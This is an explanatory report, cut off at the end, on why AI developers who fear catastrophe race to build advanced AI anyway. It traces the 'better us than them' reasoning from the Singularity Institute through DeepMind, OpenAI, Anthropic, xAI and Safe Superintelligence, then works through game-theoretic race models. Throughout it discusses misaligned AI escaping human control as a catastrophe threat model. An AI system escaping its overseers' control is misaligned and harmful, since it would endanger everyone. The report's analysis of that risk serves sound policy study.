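# Why AI developers who believe alignment is hard may race against those who believe it is easy

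## What is the "better us than them" argument?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies use the "better us than them" argument to justify building a technology that they say could end in disaster. They argue that somebody will build very powerful AI soon and may well be careless, so careful people should be among the builders. A company that accepts this argument can treat its worry about AI as a reason to build it faster.

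Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is the clearest case. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Yet in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found from the same filing that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

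Other companies are in the same position. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then describe themselves as "locked in a race" to make those products more powerful.

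Greed or confusion could explain why a developer that fears powerful AI builds it anyway, but there is also an argument that makes the fear and the building consistent. It holds that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave that ground to others. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character, makes this argument openly. It denies that the company is contradicting itself and calls its position "a calculated bet."

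### The terms

*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train such a system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they have to find out afterwards how it behaves. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. People have the same difficulty as the novice when they check a system more competent than they are.

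The *frontier* is the level of the most capable AI systems at a given time. It advances, so a company that stops improving its systems falls behind.

*Catastrophe* here means loss of control over advanced AI, or comparable large-scale and irreversible harm, which affects everyone regardless of who built the system. In ordinary investment, as David Tan (2025) points out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a firm that fails loses what it put in, and a firm that waited loses nothing. But if a misaligned AI escapes control, the firm that waited suffers along with the firm that built it. A developer that abstains therefore avoids responsibility for a catastrophe but can still be harmed by one.

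In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts imagines rival cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates. Each city fears that the others will get the treasure first, but none is sure whether its horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. Grace uses the image to show that people can race even when racing isn't in their interest. The analogy fits catastrophe in the sense above only if soldiers from any one horse go on to sack all the cities.

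This report calls a developer *cautious* if it believes alignment is hard and catastrophe is likely without great care, and *confident* if it believes alignment is easy and catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic's 2023 statement describes the range of possible beliefs. The optimistic view is that existing training methods are already largely sufficient. The intermediate view is that catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. The pessimistic view is that the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Researchers' beliefs vary along this range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task.

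*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even people who are trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. A confident developer may test its systems conscientiously but stop sooner than a more worried one would, because it thinks it has seen enough.

### The five premises

Spelled out from the cautious developer's side, the argument has five premises:

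1. Someone will build advanced AI soon, whatever we do.
2. The developer likely to build it underrates the danger.
3. We would take more care than that developer.
4. Our taking part makes a careful outcome more likely.
5. Our taking part does not add more danger than it removes.

Together, these premises imply that taking part lowers the risk, or at least does not raise it. The sentence in *Claude's Constitution* states the first three fairly openly and only implies the other two, through the word "better".

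Premise 1 rules out the possibility that nobody builds it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believes superintelligence would come without him. Askell and colleagues state the same idea as a condition. Without that condition, the cautious developer would have to compare its own AI with no AI, and a 10% to 25% chance of the end of humanity looks very different in that comparison. The word "soon" also matters, because if the rival needed thirty years, there would be time to solve alignment first and little reason to hurry.

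Given that the rival will arrive, premises 2 and 3 compare two possible builders. Grace, writing in Time in 2023, described the usual form of the worry: if a safer lab pauses, the future might be in the hands of a more reckless one. The *safety advantage* is the probability of catastrophe if the rival builds advanced AI first, minus the probability if the cautious developer does. If, for illustration, those probabilities were 30% and 20%, the safety advantage would be ten percentage points. A high estimate of the risk does not by itself defeat the argument, because a developer can think its own project has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe and still think the world is better off with it than without it.

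Premise 4 is needed because a developer's caution would change little if nobody listened to the developer and nobody used its systems. Premise 5 is needed because a new competitor may bring money and talent into the field or frighten the others into moving faster. In the invented example, if joining gives the cautious developer a one-in-four chance of being first, the overall risk falls from 30% to 27.5%. But if its arrival also makes everyone hurry, raising the risk from each developer by three percentage points, the overall risk is 30.5%, slightly higher than if it had not joined.

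Anthropic recognised this risk early, saying in its 2023 statement that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. Some of its critics think it failed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said in an interview for Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Someone can accept premises 1 to 3 in full and still agree with those researchers.

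### From believing in danger to taking care

Premise 3 is about how a developer acts, but a cautious developer is defined by its belief that alignment is hard. Taking care requires more than that belief, because it involves expensive, time-consuming steps such as running more tests, delaying a release, or abandoning a model that cost a lot to train.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster. If it did, it would make no difference who developed the AI, and the safety advantage would be zero. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing (or obliged) to hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a developer's beliefs about alignment can affect the outcome. A developer that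 expects trouble looks for it and treats a strange test result as a warning, while one that expects none has less reason to look and may attribute the same result to a bug.

This is psychologically plausible, but it is only a tendency. A worried developer may not know what to do about its worry; Anthropic wrote in 2023 that no one knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. Building advanced AI without regard for safety is also faster and easier than building it safely, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out. The belief that alignment is hard therefore gives a developer a motive to be careful and, through the "better us than them" argument, a motive to save time. Meanwhile, a confident developer may be careful because of a regulator, a lawsuit or a large customer with strict requirements. To support premise 3, a company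 has to point to what it and its rival do, because its level of alarm is weak evidence for the premise.

### Be first, be at the frontier, or hold a lead

Premise 4 doesn't specify how taking part helps. People who make the argument have at least three answers in mind, often without saying which, and how fast a developer needs to move depends on the answer.

According to the "better us than them" argument, a careful developer should build advanced AI before a careless one does. Tan calls this "benevolent preemption". A developer that believes it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to be first, which Tan calls the *saviour premium*. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander traces some of the talk of "winning" an AI race to this kind of fear, since people who think unaligned AI could destroy humanity also think it urgent to solve alignment in time. The argument is strongest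 if the first advanced system determines what happens afterwards. Tan's model, described later in this report, assumes this by having the winner take nearly everything.

**Be at the frontier.** In this version of the argument, the developer needs systems about as capable as anyone's but does not have to win. One reason is to study them. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. It added that buying access to another company's model is not enough, because some of the research requires developing the systems in-house. The other reason is to influence rivals through competition that pushes them to adopt better safety practices, which Amodei calls a *race to the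 top*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan in November 2026 that the company had sought to show that one can build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

A *lead* is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. A developer with a six-month lead can stop for five months to run tests and make repairs, and still be ahead. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 partly resembles this approach. The newsletter Memorandum reports that the company would pause only if it was ahead at the frontier and the risk of catastrophe was material. On this reasoning, the requirement to be ahead makes sense because a developer that stops while behind only falls further behind. One company can use its lead this way alone, unlike *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026),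 but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not do most of it unless the rest of the industry does too.

A careful developer might race to be first, to gain a lead it can use for safety work, or to study frontier systems and influence other companies. If it finishes a week behind its rival, it fails at the first aim but loses almost nothing on the third. Finishing a week ahead achieves the first aim but is close to useless for the second, because a week allows hardly any safety work. A company that shifts from one aim to another can therefore justify more speed than any single aim would support. Even careful writers blur these aims. For example, Tan cites Amodei's wish to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards as an example of benevolent preemption, though a company in second place can have plenty of leverage over standards.

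### Two other reasons to race

A developer may also race for the money. Tan keeps profit and the saviour premium as separate terms in his equations, and in principle the two motives can be told apart: a developer that fears only carelessness should be content if an equally careful rival wins, while one that wants the profit will not be. In practice they are hard to separate from outside, because revenue can serve both. Askell and colleagues, for example, describe Anthropic's commercial success as central to its mission because it pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence.

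The other reason is fear of a rival's power, which is much easier to mistake for the argument of this report. The fear is that a rival, such as an authoritarian state, will build an AI that works exactly as intended. Amodei appeals to this fear when he writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic's prospectus, as Nolan describes it, treats surveillance by authoritarian governments separately from the danger that a model goes out of control.

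A developer may fear both losing control of its AI and a rival using AI for bad ends. The harder alignment is, the less a rival's intentions matter, because the rival is also less likely to control its AI. If alignment is easy, the outcome depends more on who owns the AI. A developer that is unsure how hard alignment is can reasonably hold both fears, but it cannot count both at full strength, because they apply in different cases.

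They also justify different behaviour. A developer that races because it fears an accident has no reason to cut its safety work down to the rival's level, since that would remove the safety advantage that justified racing. A developer that races because it fears the rival's rule may rationally accept a greater risk of accident than the rival would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this with the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

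In public debate, people usually give several reasons for racing at once. Bengio's open letter to AI company staff, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), lists pressure from shareholders and profit, the claim that China must not get there before the United States, and each American company's belief that it alone will deploy the technology morally. "Morally" could mean careful engineering or benign use, and the companies seldom say which. Tan does not fully separate the two either. He classifies Altman's case for American-led, democratic AI as a belief in superior safety competence, but that case is a hedge against authoritarian rivals, which is mostly a claim about who should hold power.

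## Which AI companies were founded on this reasoning?

Founders, critics or both have traced at least six AI organisations to the "better us than them" argument. The quality of the evidence varies. OpenAI's founders made the argument in private emails before the company existed, and the emails later became public through a lawsuit. Anthropic's founders published their version of it two years after starting the company. Outsiders have supplied most of the reasoning attributed to DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence.

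### The Singularity Institute (2000)

The oldest case was a small charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set up in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Until 2006, its stated purpose on tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky used *Friendly* to describe an AI that acts in humanity's interests, which is roughly what people would now call an aligned AI.

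At first the founders were not very worried about AI. They assumed that a mind smarter than ours would also be more moral, and they wanted to build one as soon as possible. Around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and wanted AI to come first, but his realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020. AI would therefore arrive too late to help unless somebody sped it up.

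By about 2003 he had concluded that a superintelligent machine would not be moral by default. He still planned to build one, but now he hoped to do so before someone else built an unfriendly one. This is the "be first" version of the argument. The rival was any hypothetical group that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, without first working out how to make it friendly.

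Yudkowsky wanted to build AI himself rather than persuade others to build it safely, partly because he thought that raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, was far easier than pushing through a global political change. He also said, in a 2013 conversation about the Institute's strategy published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" on the brink of destroying the world and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with great concern from the start, far more than he saw in any existing project. In a talk from around 2011 he had said, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us," but in the 2013 conversation he added that such a project didn't have to be his own.

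The Institute never came close to building such a system, and its stated aims became more modest. In its 2011 strategic plan, the Singularity Institute described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", without specifying who would create it. Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it campaigns for an international halt. It matters here because it spread the argument among people who went on to start companies.

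### DeepMind (2010)

Shane Legg was one of those people. In September 2008, two years before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, he argued with Yudkowsky in the comments under Yudkowsky's blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). In the post, Yudkowsky described how he came to see that he could do everything right by his own standards and still get everyone killed. He also remarked that AGI researchers found it easy to imagine a newspaper headline announcing that someone else had solved the problem first.

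Legg made two objections to the plan of solving friendliness before building anything. He thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first was unlikely to be the first to build AGI. The group would also be small, and it would be attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. He told Yudkowsky that if the group wasn't first, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

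Yudkowsky's institute planned to get there before the others, and he wanted a friendly AI to come first, but in his reply he would not trade friendliness for speed. He wrote that AGI researchers had not understood even the basic problems he had already worked through, yet were saying, "If you delay, someone else will take the prize!" He thought you could not see what the problem required until you could "turn your back on your rivals and the ticking clock". Carl Shulman, another commenter, came closer to the reasoning that companies later adopted. He allowed that the argument for cutting back on precautions because a competitor is even more reckless is "not wrong", but he warned that people apply it in a biased way.

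Legg's two objections resemble two versions of the argument. His objection that safety work needs a real design to work on implies that safety researchers need to be at the frontier, and his objection that the slow group doesn't matter implies that a careful developer needs to be fast. But Legg was criticising somebody else's plan. He named no rival and did not say that he would build AGI to keep it from anyone, so the exchange doesn't show that DeepMind was founded on this reasoning.

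In a 2011 interview for the forum LessWrong, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He said the chance of human extinction soon after the arrival of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate.

Hassabis has described something like the "hold a lead" version. In an interview, he said that as systems got closer to superintelligence, the best course might be to stop pushing for performance for a while and analyse them in minute detail. He would want the world's best mathematicians to help, and said he had told one of them, Terence Tao, that the problem was more pressing than the questions mathematicians usually work on. A developer can only pause like that if nobody is close behind. Some outsiders have guessed that DeepMind's founders hoped to prevent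 a race altogether by gathering the field's talent in one safety-minded company. That would explain Hassabis's remark, but it is still a guess, and he made the remark long after the founding.

There is also little reason to think that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat the Singularity Institute, which seems to have been an influence on them more than a rival. According to accounts of the company's early days, Yudkowsky introduced Legg to the idea of AGI in a talk in 2000, and introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The two organisations had very different technical approaches, and Hassabis probably did not expect a charity that wrote mainly about theory to build a powerful AI before he did.

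### OpenAI (2015)

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked what Musk thought of Y Combinator starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". Tech Emails includes this line in its index of exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Two hours later Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

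No other founder has put the argument so plainly so early. Altman went straight from premise 1, that someone will build advanced AI whatever we do, to the idea of being first. He skipped premise 2, and didn't say that Google would be careless or name any other fault in it. The rest of the email is about structure: a non-profit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would get start-up-like pay, and the project would support regulation.

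In June 2015 Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" for individual empowerment, and said that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published. When OpenAI launched in December, the press repeated his earlier remark, made perhaps jokingly, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. The founders' public announcement was much milder. They wrote that human-level AI could do great good or great damage, and that they wanted to benefit humanity without needing to make money, but they did not mention beating Google.

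Musk testified in 2026 that he had once asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said Page answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk said that OpenAI existed because of that remark, and that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be. This account deserves some caution because it is a plaintiff's memory of a private argument from about a decade earlier. If it is accurate, Page was unworried because he didn't mind the outcome Musk feared, not because he believed alignment was easy.

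Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook fits the description better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported pretrial evidence indicating that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly and safely than Google and Facebook. The following spring, Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical" and said that machines would stay subservient to people unless "we really mess something up". When a journalist asked Musk about the comments, he wrote that AI called for caution and that its power should be widely distributed, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI".

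His answer combines two worries, and the second soon came to dominate the founders' emails. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Brockman and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one. This fear of a rival's power would apply even if DeepMind solved alignment perfectly.

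In January 2016 an acquaintance of Musk's warned that giving AI research away could make the world more dangerous. Sutskever partly agreed. He reasoned that if AI improves very suddenly at some stage, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but he thought sharing was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

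The founders' fear of DeepMind also made them hurry. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. He asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that a company building safe AGI needed the best results in the field every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wanted to go from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in AI, as soon as possible.

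Brockman wanted a limit to this. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and should be unwilling to destroy the world in a close race. He called this a "better red than dead" outlook, reversing the Cold War phrase "better dead than red", which later writers used for the opposite attitude. A few months later, OpenAI published a charter promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it.

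On the same day as Brockman's email, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, was more pessimistic. He wrote that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and that by continuing to publish its research it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and apply it at scale. This was an objection from within the founders' circle to premise 5, that taking part adds no more danger than it removes. Musk said Karpathy was "exactly right". Musk wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla, and he left its board that February.

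People dispute how much of this was sincere. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that absolute control seemed extremely important to him, and asked Altman whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation". They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. In his lawsuit, Musk claimed that Altman and the company had betrayed the non-profit's mission. Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk was the one who had wanted control (DW, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late and did not rule on their merits, so the verdict doesn't settle the dispute. Each side also had reasons to publish the emails that helped it. The email of May 2015 is still good evidence, since Altman wrote it before there was a company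 to defend.

### Anthropic (2021)

In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, left to start Anthropic. Some of them had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and had discovered *scaling laws*, the regular way AI systems improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data.

Anthropic published its founders' fullest early statement of their views in March 2023. They argued from scaling laws that if more computation reliably makes AI more capable, and the computation used in the largest systems could grow about a thousandfold in five years, then human-level AI may be close. They considered this more likely than not to be broadly right, but claimed only that the known facts supported a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. They also allowed that alignment could be anything from easy to impossible.

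Next they argued that safety research has to be experimental. They doubted that anyone could foresee the problems by reasoning alone, and thought researchers would have to try methods on real systems and revise them. The experiments also had to use large models, which differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change abruptly as they grow. A safety method that works at one size may fail at the next, so researchers need to keep testing it on larger models. The founders concluded that the world needed an institution that could both work with the largest models and put safety first, and they called this a major reason for Anthropic's existence.

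Legg had told Yudkowsky something similar in 2008, when he doubted that anyone could solve friendliness without a concrete design. The founders of Anthropic turned this point into a reason for starting a company. They name no rival, and most of their argument would hold even if Anthropic were the only AI developer. It would still need large models to study, but it could take as long as it liked over each one. Competitors matter because they advance the frontier. The founders worried that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems "far behind the frontier", slowing work they considered vital. They wrote that they had to balance this against the danger of speeding up the technology. By their account, they trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, held it back for safety research, and released it once it was less far ahead of what the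 public could already use.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude contains a shorter argument with a different emphasis. Askell and colleagues refer readers to the 2023 statement, but they base their "calculated bet" on the prospect that "developers less focused on safety" would otherwise hold the frontier. This concern about rivals replaces the earlier argument about the need to experiment on large models. They don't name the rivals. Outsiders usually assume they mean OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders came from there and promoted their company as more safety-conscious, but neither document accuses OpenAI of being less focused on safety.

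In November 2026 Amodei gave his own account of the founding. He entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, but came to see serious risks and was troubled by the question of "whether to work in the field at all". He answered that a careful company could make the industry's overall risk lower than it would be without that company, by publishing safety methods that others could use, making responsible practices attractive enough for competitors to copy (his "race to the top"), and telling the public about the dangers. This account covers both premises 4 and 5, which the 2023 statement and the constitution cover only in part.

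Amodei also wrote that the race to the top is not an attempt to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. By his account, Anthropic follows the "be at the frontier" version of the reasoning and never held the "be first" version. Elsewhere in the essay, however, he acknowledged that the approach works better for the leading company, though being ahead also accelerates the field. He also wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which is a "be first" argument about power. Because the essay is a chief executive's recollection, written more than five years after the events it describes and during a public argument about his company, it is better evidence of how Anthropic justifies itself now than of what its founders thought in 2021.

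### xAI (2023) and Safe Superintelligence (2024)

Musk founded OpenAI on this argument, then used it again in 2023 to start xAI, whose chatbot Grok competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that he had meant OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google and complained about what it became after he left. In a television interview in April 2023, he presented the new venture as a third option beside Google and OpenAI, and suggested that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be safe because it would find humans too interesting to destroy. He believed that superintelligence would come without him, which is premise 1 of the argument.

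Musk's motives are hard to read, partly because of his own testimony. At the 2026 trial he testified that AI would end up "killing us all" unless it stayed out of reach of people hoping to profit from it. *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) reports that he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. By his own premise, that makes xAI part of the danger. He did not have to explain further, because his rocket company SpaceX had acquired xAI and was in the quiet period that securities rules impose before a share sale. xAI started years behind the companies it was meant to balance, so its founding fits "be at the frontier" better than "be first".

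In November 2023 Sutskever, whom Musk had helped recruit to OpenAI, joined other directors in removing Altman as chief executive, but Altman returned within days. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said in their launch statement that they would build a safe superintelligence and no other product. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to shield their work on both from short-term commercial pressure.

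Safe Superintelligence's founders did not say that someone worse would otherwise get there first, or that anyone in particular was careless. Observers inferred that from Sutskever's history at OpenAI, and they may be right. But the founders may simply think superintelligence is worth building and believe they know how to build it safely, which would also fit their statement. The part of the statement closest to an argument for being first is the plan to go straight for superintelligence without releasing products along the way.

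### Who feared whom

| Organisation | Founders' view of the risk | Feared rival | Version of the argument | Who states the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (2000) | From about 2003, AI is dangerous unless someone solves friendliness first | Any AGI project that skips that step | Be first | Founders |
| DeepMind (2010) | Legg: AI is the century's top risk | None named | Closest to holding a lead | Mostly outsiders |
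| OpenAI (2015) | Nobody can stop AI, and it could do great damage | Google, DeepMind, Facebook | Be first | Founders, in private; motives disputed |
| Anthropic (2021) | Catastrophe is plausible; difficulty of alignment unknown | "Developers less focused on safety"; outsiders say OpenAI | Be at the frontier | Founders, mostly later |
| xAI (2023) | AI could kill everyone | Google, OpenAI | Closest to being at the frontier | Musk; motives mixed |
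| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Superintelligence needs safety work that stays ahead of capabilities | None named; outsiders say OpenAI | Closest to being first | Mostly outsiders |

Only the founders of OpenAI and xAI named the companies they feared. OpenAI's founders worried most about DeepMind, where Legg was already calling AI the greatest risk of the century before OpenAI existed. Musk later set up xAI against OpenAI, which he and Altman had started as a safer alternative to Google. If outsiders are right about Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, the last three companies in the table all began partly in reaction to OpenAI, whose founders had made safety one of their stated aims. Facebook is the clearest exception to this pattern of fearing rivals who also took the risk seriously, because its head publicly dismissed the danger. In 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who were by then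 running competing companies, all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Tan quotes it at the head of his paper.

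## How does disagreement about risk become a reason to hurry?

The AI risk statement that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed in 2023 included no probability, so two developers who both fear a catastrophe can sign it and still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. That disagreement is enough to make them race, even if one of them would much rather go slowly.

### An example with two developers

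This example and its numbers are invented. A cautious developer, C, and a confident developer, K, are both building advanced AI, and each can either go slowly or race. Each scores an outcome as the value of the prize it expects, minus one point for each percentage point of catastrophe risk.

C doesn't want a prize. It puts the risk at 10% if both go slowly, 20% if only C races, and 50% if only K races. If both race, C thinks they are equally likely to win, with a 30% risk if C wins and a 60% risk if K wins, so the overall risk is 45%.

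K puts the risk at 1% whatever anyone does, and it values winning at 10. A developer that races alone wins. If both developers go at the same pace, they have equal chances of winning, so K's expected prize is worth 5.

| | K goes slowly | K races |
|---|---|---|
| **C goes slowly** | C: −10, K: 4 | C: −50, K: 9 |
| **C races** | C: −20, K: −1 | C: −45, K: 4 |

Whatever C does, K scores five points more by racing than by going slowly. C would go slowly if K did, since −10 is better than −20. But C can see that K will race, so it races too, since −45 is better than −50. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its choice alone.

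K considers a catastrophe just as bad as C does, and expects one about as often as a careful person expects a serious accident. K scores 4 whether both race or both go slowly, while C would score 35 points more if both went slowly than if both raced. But if C slowed down, K could score 9 by racing.

Both developers have a reason to race only if they disagree about the risk. Suppose K shared C's estimates but still wanted the prize. It would score −5 if both went slowly and −40 if it raced alone. If C raced, K would score −20 by going slowly and −40 by racing. K would therefore go slowly whatever C did, and so would C. If C shared K's estimates instead, it would score −1 in every case and have no reason to race, though K would still race alone for the prize.

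K wouldn't have to accept all of C's figures to slow down, though. Racing gains K five points of prize, so K would slow down if it believed that its own racing added more than five percentage points of risk. The overall level of risk doesn't affect this choice, so K would still race if it thought the risk was 30% however fast anyone went. The fixed-risk view that Amodei rejects can therefore lead a frightened developer to race just as a confident one would.

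C's reason for racing is also fairly fragile. By C's own figures, entering the race raises the risk from a K victory from 50% to 60%. Racing is still the better choice for C only because it has a good chance of winning. If that chance fell below one in three, C would do better to stay out.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, helps explain why the two are at cross purposes. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each player's best choice whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The essay shows that the same AI race can be either game, depending on the probability of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when that probability passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold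 is 1%. For someone with K's values, who thinks doom is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%.

The essay gives both players the same estimate of the risk, whereas C and K have different ones. K is in something very close to a prisoner's dilemma, and C is in a stag hunt. C will hold back only if K does, and K won't. The author is hopeful because several heads of AI companies have said that the risk is real. Musk and Amodei have both put it at 10% or more, and Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero". But in a race like C and K's, one developer whose estimate is below the line is enough to keep both racing.

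### When the cost of catastrophe cancels out

K races because it thinks the danger is small. In Tan's model, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, developers may race just as hard even when they agree that the danger is enormous.

He imagines two players, mainly with the United States and China in mind, who could each deploy artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of the technology, I is what it costs to deploy, and π is the chance that the AI is aligned. If it isn't, each player suffers a loss of D. When the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

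Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower gets no prize but suffers the same catastrophe, with the same probability. To choose between leading and following, a player subtracts one payoff from the other, and the catastrophe drops out:

Leader minus follower: πV − I

Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*. A player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, a threshold that does not include D.

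As an invented example, suppose deployment costs 10 and the chance of alignment is 80%, which puts the threshold at 12.5. Suppose also that the technology is worth 20 and that each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The leader then expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so leading is better by 6. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the leader expects to lose 194 and the follower 200, so leading is still better by 6.

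In both cases the leader deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. It would break even only if the technology were worth 37.5 with the smaller catastrophe, or 262.5 with the larger one. Tan calls the range between the threshold for deploying and the break-even point the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range because it raises the break-even point but not the threshold.

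Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds its fire in a stand-off can expect to survive, so the follower's payoff is about zero. Because waiting offers some protection, a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. A fine that only the deployer pays would also deter, because it would lower the payoff from deploying without lowering the follower's. Tan calculates that the fine would have to be 2D to make the leader wait as long as someone who cared about both players' losses would. He concedes that nobody could post that much as collateral.

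### The saviour premium

So far the two players have believed that they are equally safe. Tan then lets a player think that its own AI has a better chance of being aligned than its rival's. If it leads, the chance that matters is π_self, and if it follows, the chance that matters is π_rival. The catastrophe no longer cancels:

Leader minus follower: π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

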